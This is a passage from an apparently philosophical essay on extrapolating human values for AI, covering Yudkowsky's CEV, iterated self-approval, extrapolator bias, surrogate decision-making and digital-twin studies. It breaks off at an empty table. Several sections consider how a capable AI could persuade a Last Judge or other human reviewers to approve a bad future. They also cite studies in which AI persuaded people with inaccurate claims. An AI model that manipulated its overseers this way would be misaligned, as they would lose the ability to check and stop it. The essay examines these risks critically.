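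Frankfurt answered that a person can commit himself so decisively that no question about higher orders remains. In later work he compared this with checking a sum. Someone who has added up the figures twice and is confident that further checks would give the same total can reasonably stop. But agreement between the checks is reassuring because the sum has a correct total. Fred's commitment may be just as firm even if there is no correct answer for it to match.

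Watson instead distinguished wanting something from valuing it. A squash player who has just lost badly may want to hit his opponent in the face with his racquet, even though he sees nothing good in it. Watson thought that people deciding what to do usually ask what is worth doing, not which of their desires they would like to act on. On this view, the AI should leave out Fred's plan because Fred judges that hatred is no reason to kill. His hope of outgrowing hatred results from that judgement.

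This fits Fred's case better than an appeal to higher-order desires does, but it doesn't give the AI a neutral standard. Watson identified a person's values with what he would say, in a cool moment and without deceiving himself, makes for a good life. That raises Carlsmith's question about the cool hour again. Watson also later accepted that people can wholeheartedly do something they don't think best, perhaps because it is fun. An AI that followed only people's considered judgements could leave out a good deal of what they enjoy.

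A person's considered judgement may also be worse than his impulses. In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck is helping Jim escape from slavery, but believes this is wrong because Jim belongs to somebody else. He sets out to turn Jim in, can't go through with it, and feels ashamed of his weakness. If the AI made Huck more like the person his conscience tells him to be, Huck would betray his friend. Better information might change his mind about slavery, but if it didn't, almost any modern reader would think that improving Huck by his own standards had made him worse.

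Wishes about oneself are especially relevant to extrapolation because extrapolation changes people. A patient's wish to keep her leg matters to a surgeon in a way that her wish for a new car does not, even if she wants the car more. Similarly, Fred's hope of losing his hatred bears directly on whether an AI should weaken it. The AI therefore has good reason to consider that hope, but not to let it always override his other desires. Those desires may be much stronger, and he may care more about the things he wants than about improving himself.

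### Asking the improved self

Someone who chooses a foolish way of improving, like the man who agrees to look at the pixels, might choose differently if he were wiser. But the AI can't work out what standard he would have after being improved until it already has a standard for improving him. Carlsmith compares this to choosing a voting system by asking which one the best voting system would select.

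Adding more checks doesn't solve the problem. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself who think for a thousand years, and who may take a step in their reasoning only if another ten copies would endorse it after a thousand years of their own. He can't see why he should stop at ten copies instead of a hundred, or why the checkers shouldn't have checkers. He compares this to a game in which players try to name the largest number.

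When asked whether a few unusually wise people might have a better volition than everyone else, Yudkowsky proposed starting from people's own judgement of wisdom, because the AI has no other way to learn what they mean by "wiser". He made up the word "flongy" to explain why a starting definition is needed. Nobody can work out what definition of "flongy" they would choose if they were flongier, because they would already need a definition to know what being flongier involved.

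But people can ask what they would mean by wisdom if they knew more and thought faster. Suppose Ruth's present idea of wisdom includes listening to people she disagrees with. The AI works out what a Ruth who was wiser in this sense would be like, and what she would mean by wisdom. It then uses the wiser Ruth's definition to work out a third Ruth, and continues until the definition stops changing. Yudkowsky compares a person's volition to a mountain and the present self to its foothills, where the climb has to start. He would also have the AI keep track of the distance from the present self, which grows with each step.

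Let Sₙ be the standard a person holds after n rounds of improvement, and let F(S) be the standard held by someone improved according to S. The circular definition requires an S that satisfies S = F(S). Yudkowsky's method starts with the present standard, S₀, and computes S₁ = F(S₀), then S₂ = F(S₁), and so on. Each step uses only a standard the AI has already found.

The equation x = x² illustrates why the starting point matters. Both 0 and 1 satisfy it, so the equation alone doesn't determine which one to choose. But if we start with 0.9 and keep squaring, we move towards 0. Yudkowsky hopes that starting with a particular person will likewise determine the result.

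### Two men who both approve of themselves

Suppose Fred has two standards for judging what sort of man to be. One is mercy, and the other is a code of honour that requires revenge. Let w be the weight he gives mercy, from 0 to 1, so that honour has weight 1 − w. Each standard says he would be a better man if he cared more about it, and he listens to each in proportion to its weight. The pull of mercy on the next Fred is therefore w times w, and the pull of honour is (1 − w) times (1 − w). Dividing by the total makes the new weights add up to 1:

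new w = w² / (w² + (1 − w)²)

Here is what happens to a Fred who slightly prefers mercy and a Fred who slightly prefers honour.

| Weight on mercy at the start | After 1 step | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.599 | 0.691 | 0.833 | 0.961 | 0.998 |
| 0.45 | 0.401 | 0.309 | 0.167 | 0.039 | 0.002 |

The pattern arises because each step squares the ratio of mercy's weight to honour's. For the first Fred, the ratio starts at about 1.22 and rises to 1.49, 2.23 and then 4.98. Any ratio above 1 keeps growing, and any ratio below 1 shrinks towards 0. A Fred who began with mercy's weight at exactly 0.5 would stay there, but any small change in that weight would move him towards one extreme or the other.

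At the end, one Fred cares only about mercy and the other only about honour. Each approves of himself completely, since the formula returns 1 for 1 and 0 for 0. Each would also recover from a small doubt. If something briefly lowered the merciful Fred's weight on mercy to 0.99, his next round of reflection would raise it to about 0.9999. The honourable Fred would recover just as quickly from a moment of pity.

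The two men went through the same steps in the same order, so their endpoints differ only because they started in different places. The refugee worker's possible selves, by contrast, differed because of the paths they took. The two men could even be the same man on two evenings, one of them after a quarrel with Steve. If the AI could measure Fred's starting weight only to within 0.05, it couldn't determine from a reading of 0.52 which endpoint was his, and it would have to treat the question as unsettled.

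Real people may not reflect like this. Someone who thinks every virtue goes bad in excess might move towards balance. If we replace the squares in the formula with square roots, every Fred who gives any weight to both standards ends up at 0.5, and he approves of that result too. A man who wishes he were more playful whenever he is serious, and more serious whenever he is playful, might never settle. The final values therefore depend both on how a person actually revises his standards and on the definition of improvement that the programmers initially give the AI.

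### What self-approval proves

Iteration solves the problem of where to begin, because the first step uses Fred's present standards. It also replaces a circular question with a series of questions that each have an answer. And it rules out some endpoints that Fred would approve of once he reached them. Carlsmith points out that a person brainwashed into wanting only paperclips could come to regard the brainwashing as "seeing the light". An AI that starts from Fred's own standards and makes no mistakes shouldn't arrive at that endpoint, because nothing in those standards favours paperclips.

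But it doesn't show that Fred should trust the man at the end. The Fred who started at 0.55 thought honour mattered almost as much as mercy, and his final self doesn't value it at all. He might see this as overcoming a bad code, or he might feel that he had lost nearly half of what he cared about. The final self will call it an improvement because he is judging by the values he ended up with. Even if each self along the way approved the next, the first Fred may never have agreed to give up honour altogether.

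Reaching a steady state doesn't settle this either, because it means only that more of the same kind of reflection would change nothing. The merciful Fred might still change his mind if he spent a year with Steve's victims, or if the AI used a different method of improvement.

Carlsmith concludes that self-ratification is "too cheap", because a process that changes people's values usually also gives them a reason to approve of it. Someone brainwashed into maximizing paperclips approves of the brainwashing because it led to more paperclips. Someone who became an egoist by reading a novel is glad he read it because it freed him from worrying about other people.

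Such approval is only weak evidence that a procedure is trustworthy. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 95% of trustworthy procedures produce people who approve of them, and so do 90% of untrustworthy ones. Someone who began by thinking a procedure had a 50% chance of being trustworthy should raise that to only about 51% after learning that the person it produced approved of it, since 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 0.51.

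Disapproval would give him much stronger evidence. With the same numbers, 5% of trustworthy procedures and 10% of untrustworthy ones produce people who reject them, so the chance that the procedure is trustworthy would fall to a third. An AI should therefore ask its extrapolated selves whether they regret how they came about, even though it learns very little if they don't. If the altruist heard that he would become an egoist and be glad of it, he would know hardly more about the novel than before. But if he heard that even as an egoist he would wish he had never opened it, he would have a good reason not to read it.

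## How far the extrapolator shapes the result

An AI working out what Fred would want can infer from his hope of outgrowing hatred which motive to weaken. But Fred has probably never considered how many years of growth the AI should model, or whether his extrapolated self should read the novel that turns people into egoists. The extrapolator, meaning whoever or whatever designs and runs the process, has to settle these questions for him. If different answers lead to different Freds, some of what the final Fred wants comes from the extrapolator.

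### Choices an extrapolator can't avoid

Any extrapolation of humanity involves at least five choices:

- **Whom to include.** Yudkowsky starts with the billions of people now alive. He refuses to let programmers pick out the wise by their own criteria, which he calls "taking over the world by proxy".
- **What counts as knowledge.** A woman who has read how many hens live in cages knows a fact about them. The extrapolator must decide whether she also needs to have stood in the shed.
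- **How far to go.** Yudkowsky's illustrations include having someone think for a year and seeing what they believe after growing up for fifty years. Few people have any wish that favours one of these numbers over the other.
- **In what order.** Besides the order of learning, the AI needs an order for its own questions, such as which desires Fred wants counted and what sort of AI he wants.
- **When to stop.** The AI could accept the first answer that enough people agree on, or continue until further reflection changes nothing.

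Leaving one of these out of the program wouldn't avoid the choice, because the AI would then follow whatever default its design happened to contain.

The first choice can also determine who makes the later ones. Yudkowsky thinks that if only 20% of humanity cared about niceness, the other 80% might vote to rewrite the procedure to count only themselves. He calls this "a real possibility", but won't add a rule against it because he would then be deciding the outcome himself.

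Even Yudkowsky's decision to start by combining everyone's extrapolated wishes, instead of giving each person an AI that follows only their own, favours one side of a moral dispute. He reasons that a collective procedure could later split itself into individual ones, while individual procedures could never redesign the whole arrangement. A libertarian questioner objected that this lets a majority coerce individuals. Yudkowsky replied that he is wrong to start this way if libertarianism is correct, but that he chose the option people could reverse. But they could reverse it only if the extrapolated majority agreed, and the libertarian objected to giving the majority that kind of power.

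Ethical precautions can affect the result too. Yudkowsky wants the AI to avoid modelling people in such detail that the models become conscious. He worries that this restriction might bias the extrapolation or prevent it from addressing some moral questions, including what makes a simulation conscious.

He accepts that different reasonable starting definitions "may fall into different self-consistent attractors", meaning each could lead to its own stable endpoint. They might instead all lead to the same one. The AI could survey the possibilities to see whether one stood out as best.

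Yudkowsky compares the programmers' influence with that of a bird chirping outside their window, since small things often have large effects. He offers to choose the AI's random settings by rolling dice. This makes it harder for programmers to favour themselves, which helps with the complaint that somebody else is ruling Fred. But if a dice roll determines whether Fred ends up merciful or vengeful, the resulting values still aren't his.

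### Advice for al-Qaeda's programmers

Yudkowsky guards against self-serving choices mainly with a story about al-Qaeda programmers building an AI. They are skilled enough to build a safe one and cautious enough to suspect they have made moral mistakes they can't see. They wonder what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was building one. Telling him to implement the Qur'an would be useless, since he would never do it. They need advice that he would accept and that they would be willing to follow themselves.

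Yudkowsky thinks the terrorists would tell him not to trust his present self, but to extrapolate a version of himself who knew more and had grown up further with the rest of humanity. Since they couldn't persuade him to include only Muslims, they would ask him to include everybody. He then asks what advice he would give them, and follows it himself.

The test excludes the most blatant abuses. A man who thinks he should own the world can't recommend that policy to a stranger, because the stranger would name himself as the owner. For the same reason, Yudkowsky won't write a list of rights into the AI, since he wouldn't want the terrorists to write in theirs.

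The test doesn't pick out a single procedure, though. In the story, the terrorists recommend extrapolating to medium distance because only a quarter of the world is Muslim and they expect the rest to see the truth of Islam after enough reflection. An atheist might accept the same distance because he expects religion to fade. Once either side could predict the result, it would have a reason to argue for a shorter or longer distance, and both could defend their choice as general advice. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether two cautious projects would have anything to fight over. He suggests that they could agree not to care as long as neither knew. That agreement would depend on their ignorance, which a better AI would reduce.

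The test also assumes that everyone involved trusts reflection. Miriam, who thinks she sees most clearly in prayer, might advise the atheist to pray. He would refuse, so the test would exclude her advice. It would keep advice to think longer and learn more, because both he and the imaginary terrorists already accept it. The test is therefore fairer when people disagree about conclusions than when they disagree about how to reach them.

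### Three attempts

An extrapolator who dislikes the first result may be tempted to adjust the procedure and try again. Yudkowsky calls this "gerrymandering" when someone tries one acceptable procedure after another to find one that suits them. He would allow about three attempts, but says programmers should be extremely reluctant to make sixteen.

He equates three attempts with 1.6 bits of influence over the future. A bit is the amount of information needed to choose between two equally likely options, so choosing among n such options takes log₂ n bits, which is about 1.6 for three options and 4 for sixteen.

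The more procedures an extrapolator tries, the more likely it is that at least one gives the result the extrapolator would like. If each candidate procedure independently has a 10% chance of giving that result, the chance that at least one of n procedures gives it is 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

| Procedures tried | Chance that at least one gives the preferred result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 16 | 81% |
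| 20 | 88% |

An extrapolator can shape the result without being dishonest. A programmer who finds a result bizarre may sincerely conclude that the code contains an error, but she has no reason to look for one when she likes the result. After twenty rounds of debugging, she could easily end up with her own opinions and believe they were humanity's.

Real procedures wouldn't be independent, because similar ones would tend to agree. If all twenty were certain to give the same answer, trying them all would leave her chance at 10%. So the danger depends on how much the result varies with the procedure, and nobody would know that before trying several.

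Even the limited search that Yudkowsky allows the AI could include twenty combinations, from ten distances and two orders of evaluation. But the AI would accept the first result with enough agreement among people and, unlike the programmer, wouldn't compare results with anyone's preferences. The 88% figure would apply only if somebody chose among the results afterwards, or set the limits of the search knowing what it would find.

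A limit on attempts is also much weaker against an extrapolator who can predict well. She could predict the results of many procedures, run only the one whose result she liked, and report a single attempt. To prevent this, programmers would have to publish their choices and reasons before anyone could forecast the results, and outsiders would need to check that they had.

Some of Yudkowsky's suggestions for later attempts cause a different problem, because they would make the replacement that critics fear part of the design. If extrapolating actual humanity failed, he would consider extrapolating an idealized generic human, perhaps with a push towards altruism, or an imaginary civilization of unusually nice people. Such a civilization might treat everyone well, but it wouldn't be an extrapolation of Fred, Miriam or anyone else alive.

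### Insight or manipulation

Deciding what counts as knowledge is especially difficult for the extrapolator when learning something changes a person's values. Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* describes a novel that would turn an altruist into an egoist, though it contains no falsehoods. An AI told to supply full information might include the novel, while one told to protect the altruist from manipulation might leave it out.

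Carlsmith's second case is a machine that produces bliss. People who spend time in it regularly come to think that doing so is the highest good, because it sends strong reward signals to their brains. If a man who values his friendships and his work learns that the machine would change him this way, it may be that it would show him how good the experience really is, or that it would addict him. He can't tell which from the reward signals alone, because travel, good food and falling in love change people's values in roughly the same way.

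The test rejects persuasion that would have worked regardless of its content. The novel passes, but the machine may not. If the machine's designers could attach the same bliss to counting bricks, and users then came to think that counting bricks was the highest good, the test would count against the machine.

But the test also counts against people's love of their home towns. If the extrapolator removed every attachment that could have had a different object, Fred would lose many of the things he cares about most.

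The test also loses its usual justification if there is no independent truth about values. People distrust a speaker who can argue convincingly for any conclusion because his success is no evidence that he is right. But Carlsmith points out that, on the view he is examining, there is nothing independent to be right about.

The altruist could still object to the novel by his present standards, perhaps because it exploits his loneliness. That objection seems better than the test, because it explains what is wrong with this particular influence. But then the extrapolator has to decide which of the altruist's standards apply to a book he has never read.

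### What AI can do with arguments

Evidence on AI persuasion suggests how much the way someone presents information can matter. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, report four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who included four world champions and had prepared in advance.

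In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to an AI raised the average donation by about 21p, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7p.

The AI's advantage seems to come largely from making more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the average number of claims predicted how persuasive each type of persuader was better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied when more of its claims were false.

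This looks suspicious by the test of content, because false claims apparently persuaded people about as well as true ones. But Hackenburg and colleagues didn't randomly assign people to hear true or false claims, so the pattern doesn't prove that accuracy made no difference. Some participants probably changed their minds for good reasons, after learning facts they hadn't known, though the same conversation could also contain manipulation.

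When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9. An AI that modelled what Fred would think "after considering the arguments" would therefore need to specify how quickly he heard them and how long afterwards to ask him.

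The persuaders in these experiments argued for only one side. An honest extrapolator would present the opposing case too, which might remove much of the effect. But it would still decide which arguments to include and how much space to give each.

### How well relatives stand in for patients

People already act on predictions of what somebody else would want. When patients can't make medical decisions, doctors often ask a surrogate, such as a relative, to choose what the patient would have chosen. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz et al., 2006) reviewed 16 studies of how well this works. Patients said which treatments they would want in imaginary situations, and their surrogates independently guessed their answers. Across 19,526 paired answers from 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, the surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen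 them or had discussed treatment with them beforehand.

Later results are broadly similar. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review of studies involving cognitive impairment, reports a median agreement of 71%. Some of the studies it covers did find that discussion helped, so it may be too early to conclude that discussion is useless.

High agreement can also be misleading. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* reports 76.5% agreement overall between surrogates and patients. In one scenario, surrogates correctly predicted whether 192 of 200 patients would want a clot-dissolving drug instead of no treatment. But 195 of the patients wanted it, so a stranger could have done better by always guessing yes.

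Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, tested a rule of this kind. The rule predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if the treatment gave them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate. It was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates were right in 78.4% of the same scenarios. The surrogates' long relationships with the patients apparently didn't make them more accurate than the rule on these fairly easy questions.

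Relatives often overestimate how well they know a person's wishes. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) studied 667 Swiss adults aged 50 or over and their partners. More than 80% thought they knew their partner's end-of-life wishes rather well or very well, but the share who answered correctly ranged from 35% to 81%, depending on the question. They usually knew whether something was important to their partner, but not how important.

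Stand-ins may also bring in their own attitudes. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* concludes that surrogates try to respect their partner's wishes but can't entirely put their own aside. Some errors may arise because surrogate and partner differ in how much risk they would accept. A wife might know that her husband hates hospitals and still be more willing than he would be to try an operation with a 20% chance of success.

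An AI could be much more accurate than a relative, but accuracy might not be all that patients want. Shalowitz and colleagues ask whether patients care more about which decisions get made or about who makes them. A man might prefer his daughter to decide even if he knew that his wishes could be predicted more accurately from a database.

### Models of named people

Researchers build "digital twins", language models that use information about a particular person to answer questions as that person would. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) describe two earlier studies in which twins matched people's answers 85% and 88% as well as the people themselves did when asked again. In their own, harder test, participants who had already answered more than 500 questions about themselves took part in 19 new studies, and their twins answered the same new questions.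 These studies measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article.

Accuracy in the table below is 1 minus the average gap between a twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the scale. Correlation measures how well the twins reproduce differences between people.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers without a model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
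| None (the model's usual answers) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The detailed information made the twins better at distinguishing people, but barely brought their answers closer to what each person said. For example, suppose two similar people answer 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale. Twins based on demographics might both answer 3, while detailed twins might answer 3 and 5. The detailed twins put the two people in the right order, but each answer is still off by one point.

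Peng and colleagues found five systematic errors. The twins' answers varied too little, relied on demographic stereotypes, and were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. The answers also reflected characteristic opinions, for example more trust in other people, more willingness to pay taxes for healthcare, and more acceptance of algorithms in hiring than the people being simulated expressed. Finally, the answers were too rational and showed too much knowledge. Changing the underlying model, including to GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, didn't solve the problem.

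*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which tests personality predictions, similarly finds that models often achieved a low average error by keeping their predictions close to what is typical of people in general. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only for some traits.

The twins' last two errors are the most worrying for extrapolation, because they resemble improvements. CEV is supposed to model people who know more and think better, and Yudkowsky expects them to be kinder. Suppose an AI reports that an extrapolated Fred would trust strangers and pay more tax for hospitals. Fred might really come to hold these views if he knew more and thought better, or the AI might have given him the opinions it gives everybody. Researchers can check an ordinary twin by asking the real person, but they can't ask the extrapolated Fred. The real Fred's disagreement wouldn't prove an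 error, since the AI is supposed to predict how his views would change.

### From today's answers to future values

Even a perfect twin would only reproduce what Fred thinks now. To extrapolate him, the AI must also predict how he would respond to things he hasn't yet heard, and current models do this poorly even for a single step. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) matched each participant with a model based on their demographic and personality data. The models were used to predict the participants' views after they had read other people's messages. They failed altogether unless they were given the participants' initial views, and they couldn't predict which comments people would find convincing.

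That failure matters more over many steps, because each prediction becomes the starting point for the next. A small mistake about how Fred responds to one argument could lead the model to predict different friends and books for him, much as an early draw changes the later odds in the urn.

Forecasts over years are harder still. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) includes a task where a model predicts a person's 2019 answers to a long-running American survey from their earlier answers, but describes this kind of forecasting as unsolved. *Beyond Static Snapshots* (2026) reports improvements of up to about a third over a basic method in predicting how the values of groups, not individuals, change. A group forecast might help CEV find broad agreement, but it wouldn't show how Fred's own values would change.

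An extrapolation is meant to show what Fred would value if he had learned and reflected under better conditions. Even a better forecast of his real future values wouldn't show this, since by 2046 he may have changed because he got ill, fell for propaganda or tired of arguing. The better conditions may never occur. Medicine has a milder version of this problem. Shalowitz and colleagues point out that researchers test surrogates on imaginary situations because they can't find out what patients want while the patients are incapacitated.

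Researchers could at least measure how much the result depends on the extrapolator by giving several independent teams the same information about Fred and Miriam and asking each team to extrapolate both. If one team's Fred was more like its own Miriam than like another team's Fred, the results would reflect the teams more than the people. Agreement between the teams would be reassuring only if they had used different models and methods, since a shared model could give every team the same mistaken Fred.

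## Whether ratification by actual people can check the result

Several independent teams could extrapolate Fred's volition and get the same answer without anyone asking Fred what he thought of it. An AI could show its result to living people before acting and let them refuse. That would largely answer the objection about authority, because people would be agreeing to a specific result. But they would lack the knowledge that the extrapolation was meant to add, so they might refuse because of the mistakes it was meant to correct.

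### The Last Judge

Yudkowsky suggested that the programmers might appoint a Last Judge, someone tolerant and broad-minded who would look at the predicted outcome before the AI started work. The judge could only answer 1 to go ahead or 0 to stop. He wasn't sure anyone would need a Last Judge. His general rule was not to trust any part of a system until it worked better than the people relying on it, so programmers shouldn't start an AI until it was better than they were at checking whether such an AI worked sensibly. He expected a fuller theory of safe AI to settle whether a human should also check the predicted outcome.

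He limits the judge to stopping the AI because he thinks correcting its output would amount to taking over the world. As he puts it, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." A programmer who edits the outcome replaces humanity's wishes with her own, but one who switches the AI off has only declined to take part. Until the AI starts for good, he says, a refusal leaves humanity no worse off than before.

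A programmer who can rebuild the AI after every refusal until she likes the result can use her veto to steer the outcome. The claim that a refusal does no harm is also doubtful on Yudkowsky's own view, since he warns in his essay that careless AI projects may wipe out humanity unless somebody builds a safe AI first. A judge who believed this might approve an ugly future because she expected humanity to die out otherwise.

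Yudkowsky gives an example of how hard the judge's job could be. Suppose extrapolated humanity decided to let babies become super-infants instead of ordinary adults. She would see the weeping parents, read wise-sounding arguments for the policy, and have to decide whether the parents' grief was a reason to shut down the AI. He doesn't expect this to happen, but admits he wouldn't get ten such questions right.

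Arbital describes two ways the ancient Greeks could have gone wrong with their own CEV. If they looked at the result, they might be horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle and throw it away. If they virtuously refused to look, an error in the program might turn them all into paperclips. Looking is also dangerous, because a simulated future could contain something that takes over the mind of whoever sees it. Arbital therefore suggests having a single volunteer look. If she answers 0 to reject the result, no other information should reach the programmers. For example, she might sit in a room with explosives that go off if she answers 0.

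The explosives would stop the programmers from learning what humanity had wanted and then adjusting the next version to suit themselves. But the programmers also couldn't learn what had gone wrong, so their next attempt would be little better than a guess. The judge would also have an obvious motive to approve the result, because she would die if she rejected it.

### People of 1800 looking at 2000

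Yudkowsky asks whether the past should have a veto over the future, and imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. All of them would have trouble with parts of its culture, such as MTV. Some would be horrified that the federal government had forced every state to accept what they regarded as a few people's opinion about whether black people were persons. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but even most of them would recoil from marriages between black and white people, and might wonder whether abolition was a good idea if it led there.

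He concludes that something about humanity's distant future will certainly horrify us, no matter how good that future is, because moral improvement looks wrong to people who haven't yet improved. For example, a judge in 1800 who rejected any future that horrified her would have kept slavery.

But it matters a great deal who judges. About one in six people living in the United States in 1800 was enslaved, and they would have judged the year 2000 very differently from their owners. The example is a good argument against giving the powerful people of 1800 a veto, but a weaker one against ratification by everybody, including those who suffer under present arrangements.

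We think the people of 1800 would have been wrong to refuse our world, but we are judging by values that our world gave us. The inhabitants of almost any future would think we were wrong to refuse theirs, even if they valued paperclips. To show that a refusal in 1800 would have been a mistake, we have to point to something besides our own approval, such as what slavery did to the people who endured it.

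### Shock and persuasion

If every good future contains something horrifying, the judge can't rely on horror alone to identify a bad one. A check that rejects whatever shocks people will block moral growth. Letting the AI explain the shocking parts could help, but a very capable AI might be able to make any future sound reasonable, and the judge's approval would then give no protection against a bad one.

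A stricter judge can prevent more disasters but also reject more good futures. Suppose, for illustration, that out of 100 attempts at CEV, 80 would lead to good futures and 20 to disasters. A strict judge refuses 95% of the disasters, but also 80% of the good futures because it finds them shocking. A tolerant judge refuses half of the disasters and only 10% of the good futures.

| Judge | Good futures approved | Disasters approved |
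|---|---|---|
| Strict | 16 | 1 |
| Tolerant | 72 | 10 |
| Persuaded every time | 80 | 20 |

The tolerant judge approves 56 more good futures than the strict one, but also nine more disasters. That is worthwhile only if a disaster is less than about six times as bad as a good future is good, with both measured against stopping. Yudkowsky asks for a tolerant judge, but this seems risky if the disasters include extinction. Repeated attempts increase the risk. If her errors were independent, a project whose attempts would all end in disaster would have about an 88% chance of getting past her within three attempts.

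A better judge would distinguish between kinds of shock. Someone in 1800 who saw a mixed marriage in 2000 could ask whether the couple objected to it. Yudkowsky lists other things a future might contain, such as the end of private property, legalized rape, and everyone being moved into computers whether they like it or not. The last two have victims who object, and a judge would be right to give their objections more weight than her own disgust at the unfamiliar.

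Much of what was good about 2000 would have passed this test. But the test relies on the moral view that a practice is wrong mainly because of what it does to people who object to it. Many people in 1800 wouldn't have shared that view, and many don't now. A future in which the AI had altered everyone to be content would also pass easily. To catch this, the judge would also have to ask how people became content, which is much harder to tell from a glimpse of their lives.

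Another option is to give the judge two accounts of the future, one by an AI arguing for it and one by an equally capable AI arguing against it. That would help reveal hidden facts, since each AI would have a reason to expose what the other left out. It would help less with questions of value, where the more persuasive AI isn't necessarily right.

### If someone disagrees with the CEV

Yudkowsky mostly considers disagreement from the point of view of someone living under a CEV that is already running. He gives several reasons why he might dislike something it did. He might have overlooked some considerations, or he might be an ornery person who would find fault with anything. His own extrapolated volition might disagree with humanity's. The extrapolation might be mistaken, or a different initial dynamic might have worked out differently.

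The first two are reasons to doubt his own objection. The others are reasons to think that the CEV has overruled him, misread humanity or produced a result that came from an accident of design. All of these could feel the same to him. He doesn't treat any of them as a reason to defer, because he sees a CEV as a human creation that reflects humanity in an odd but useful way and has no moral authority.

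He nevertheless calls it silly and harmful to argue with one's own extrapolated volition, because that means inventing objections to a conclusion one would otherwise have reached. This makes sense if the extrapolation is accurate, but people argue partly to find out whether it is. Fred could think what he liked, but his objection to what the CEV did would change very little unless the extrapolation already implied that it should. Before the AI starts, by contrast, the Last Judge can stop everything by disagreeing, so Fred's objection has real force only if the judge shares it.

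An AI could give people's disagreement more weight without giving everyone a veto. If it predicted that people would accept a policy after learning certain facts, but most of them learned the facts and still objected, that would be evidence of a mistake in the extrapolation. Someone would have to write down the prediction beforehand, because otherwise the AI could always reply that people hadn't learned enough yet.

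### Other designs

A single judge is easy to choose badly, easy to pressure and hard to replace. Other ways of consulting actual people have different weaknesses:

| Design | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | Plain disasters and gross errors | Anything outside her sympathies or understanding |
| Majority vote | Harms that most voters recognize | Harms to minorities and to those without a vote |
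| Individual vetoes | Harms to anyone who can object | Most improvements, which somebody will block |
| Trial with a way back | Harms that people notice by living with them | Slow or permanent harms, and changes to the voters themselves |
| Small approved steps | Sudden changes for the worse | A long series of changes in one direction |

A majority is more reliable than one judge if people are usually right and make their mistakes independently. With nine judges who each have an 80% chance of judging correctly, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if a future is so shocking that each judge has only a 40% chance of judging it correctly, the majority is right about 27% of the time, so consulting more people makes the verdict less reliable. The free adult men of 1800, for example, would have been wrong more often than right about mixed marriages. People are also unlikely to make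 their mistakes independently if one AI explains the future to all of them.

Individual vetoes protect minorities much better. However, if one person in a million refused a plan, a world of eight billion people would produce about 8,000 vetoes. The parliament of the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth let any deputy break up its session, and foreign powers found they could paralyse the country by bribing one. Vetoes work better if each person can block only changes to their own body or mind. Miriam could then refuse to let an AI alter her faith, but she couldn't block changes to the world she shares with everyone else.

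Stockholm tried the fourth design in 2006, when it charged drivers for entering the city centre for seven months and then held a referendum. Most residents had opposed the charge beforehand. Traffic fell by about a fifth, opinion shifted, and a narrow majority in the city voted to keep the charge. Voters could compare the two arrangements because they had lived under both, and the city could end the charge if they rejected it. Many surrounding municipalities held their own votes, in which most voters opposed the charge, so the result depended on who counted as affected.

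The Stockholmers may have just got used to the charge rather than learned something. This hardly matters for a road toll, but if an AI's policy changed what people cared about, they might vote to keep it for the same reason that someone brainwashed into loving paperclips approves of the brainwashing. A trial is most informative when it doesn't change the voters' values.

*Maximum Entropy Morality Metaplastic Constitutionalism And The Dynamic Virtues* (2026) makes a speculative proposal that would provide something like a permanent way to reverse a mistaken result. An AI would protect the people and institutions that moral thinking needs in order to continue, along with a minimum level of welfare for every existing being whose welfare matters, rather than pursue a final definition of the good or obey a particular person or body unconditionally. Under such a constitution, a mistaken result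 would do less damage because someone would still be around to contest it. But the constitution's designers would have to decide which institutions moral thinking needs, and people who wanted a different kind of society might find that decision very hard to undo.

### Approval in small steps

A commenter on *On the limits of idealized values* suggests approaching a better version of oneself in small steps, with each version approving the next. The commenter is probably the AI researcher Paul Christiano, because the comment mentions an earlier scheme that resembles one of his. Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) outlines a way to specify an AI's goal through a procedure instead of a list of values. He claimed that this was the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible results, but he didn't think it solved the problem of controlling AI.

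Each baby step is small enough for the person taking it to understand. The commenter thinks the first few steps are the most valuable, because they could remove obvious problems such as the risk of extinction or destructive conflict. People who no longer had to avert catastrophe would probably be better at deciding how to improve themselves further. After that, the method quickly loses its value, and hard questions remain about which ways of improving are best.

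To see what can go wrong, picture a person's values as an arrow. Each step of the extrapolation turns the arrow by 5 degrees, and everyone approves of a turn that small. The cosine of the angle between two arrows measures how closely they agree. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

| Steps taken | Angle from the start | Agreement with the previous step | Agreement with the start |
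|---|---|---|---|
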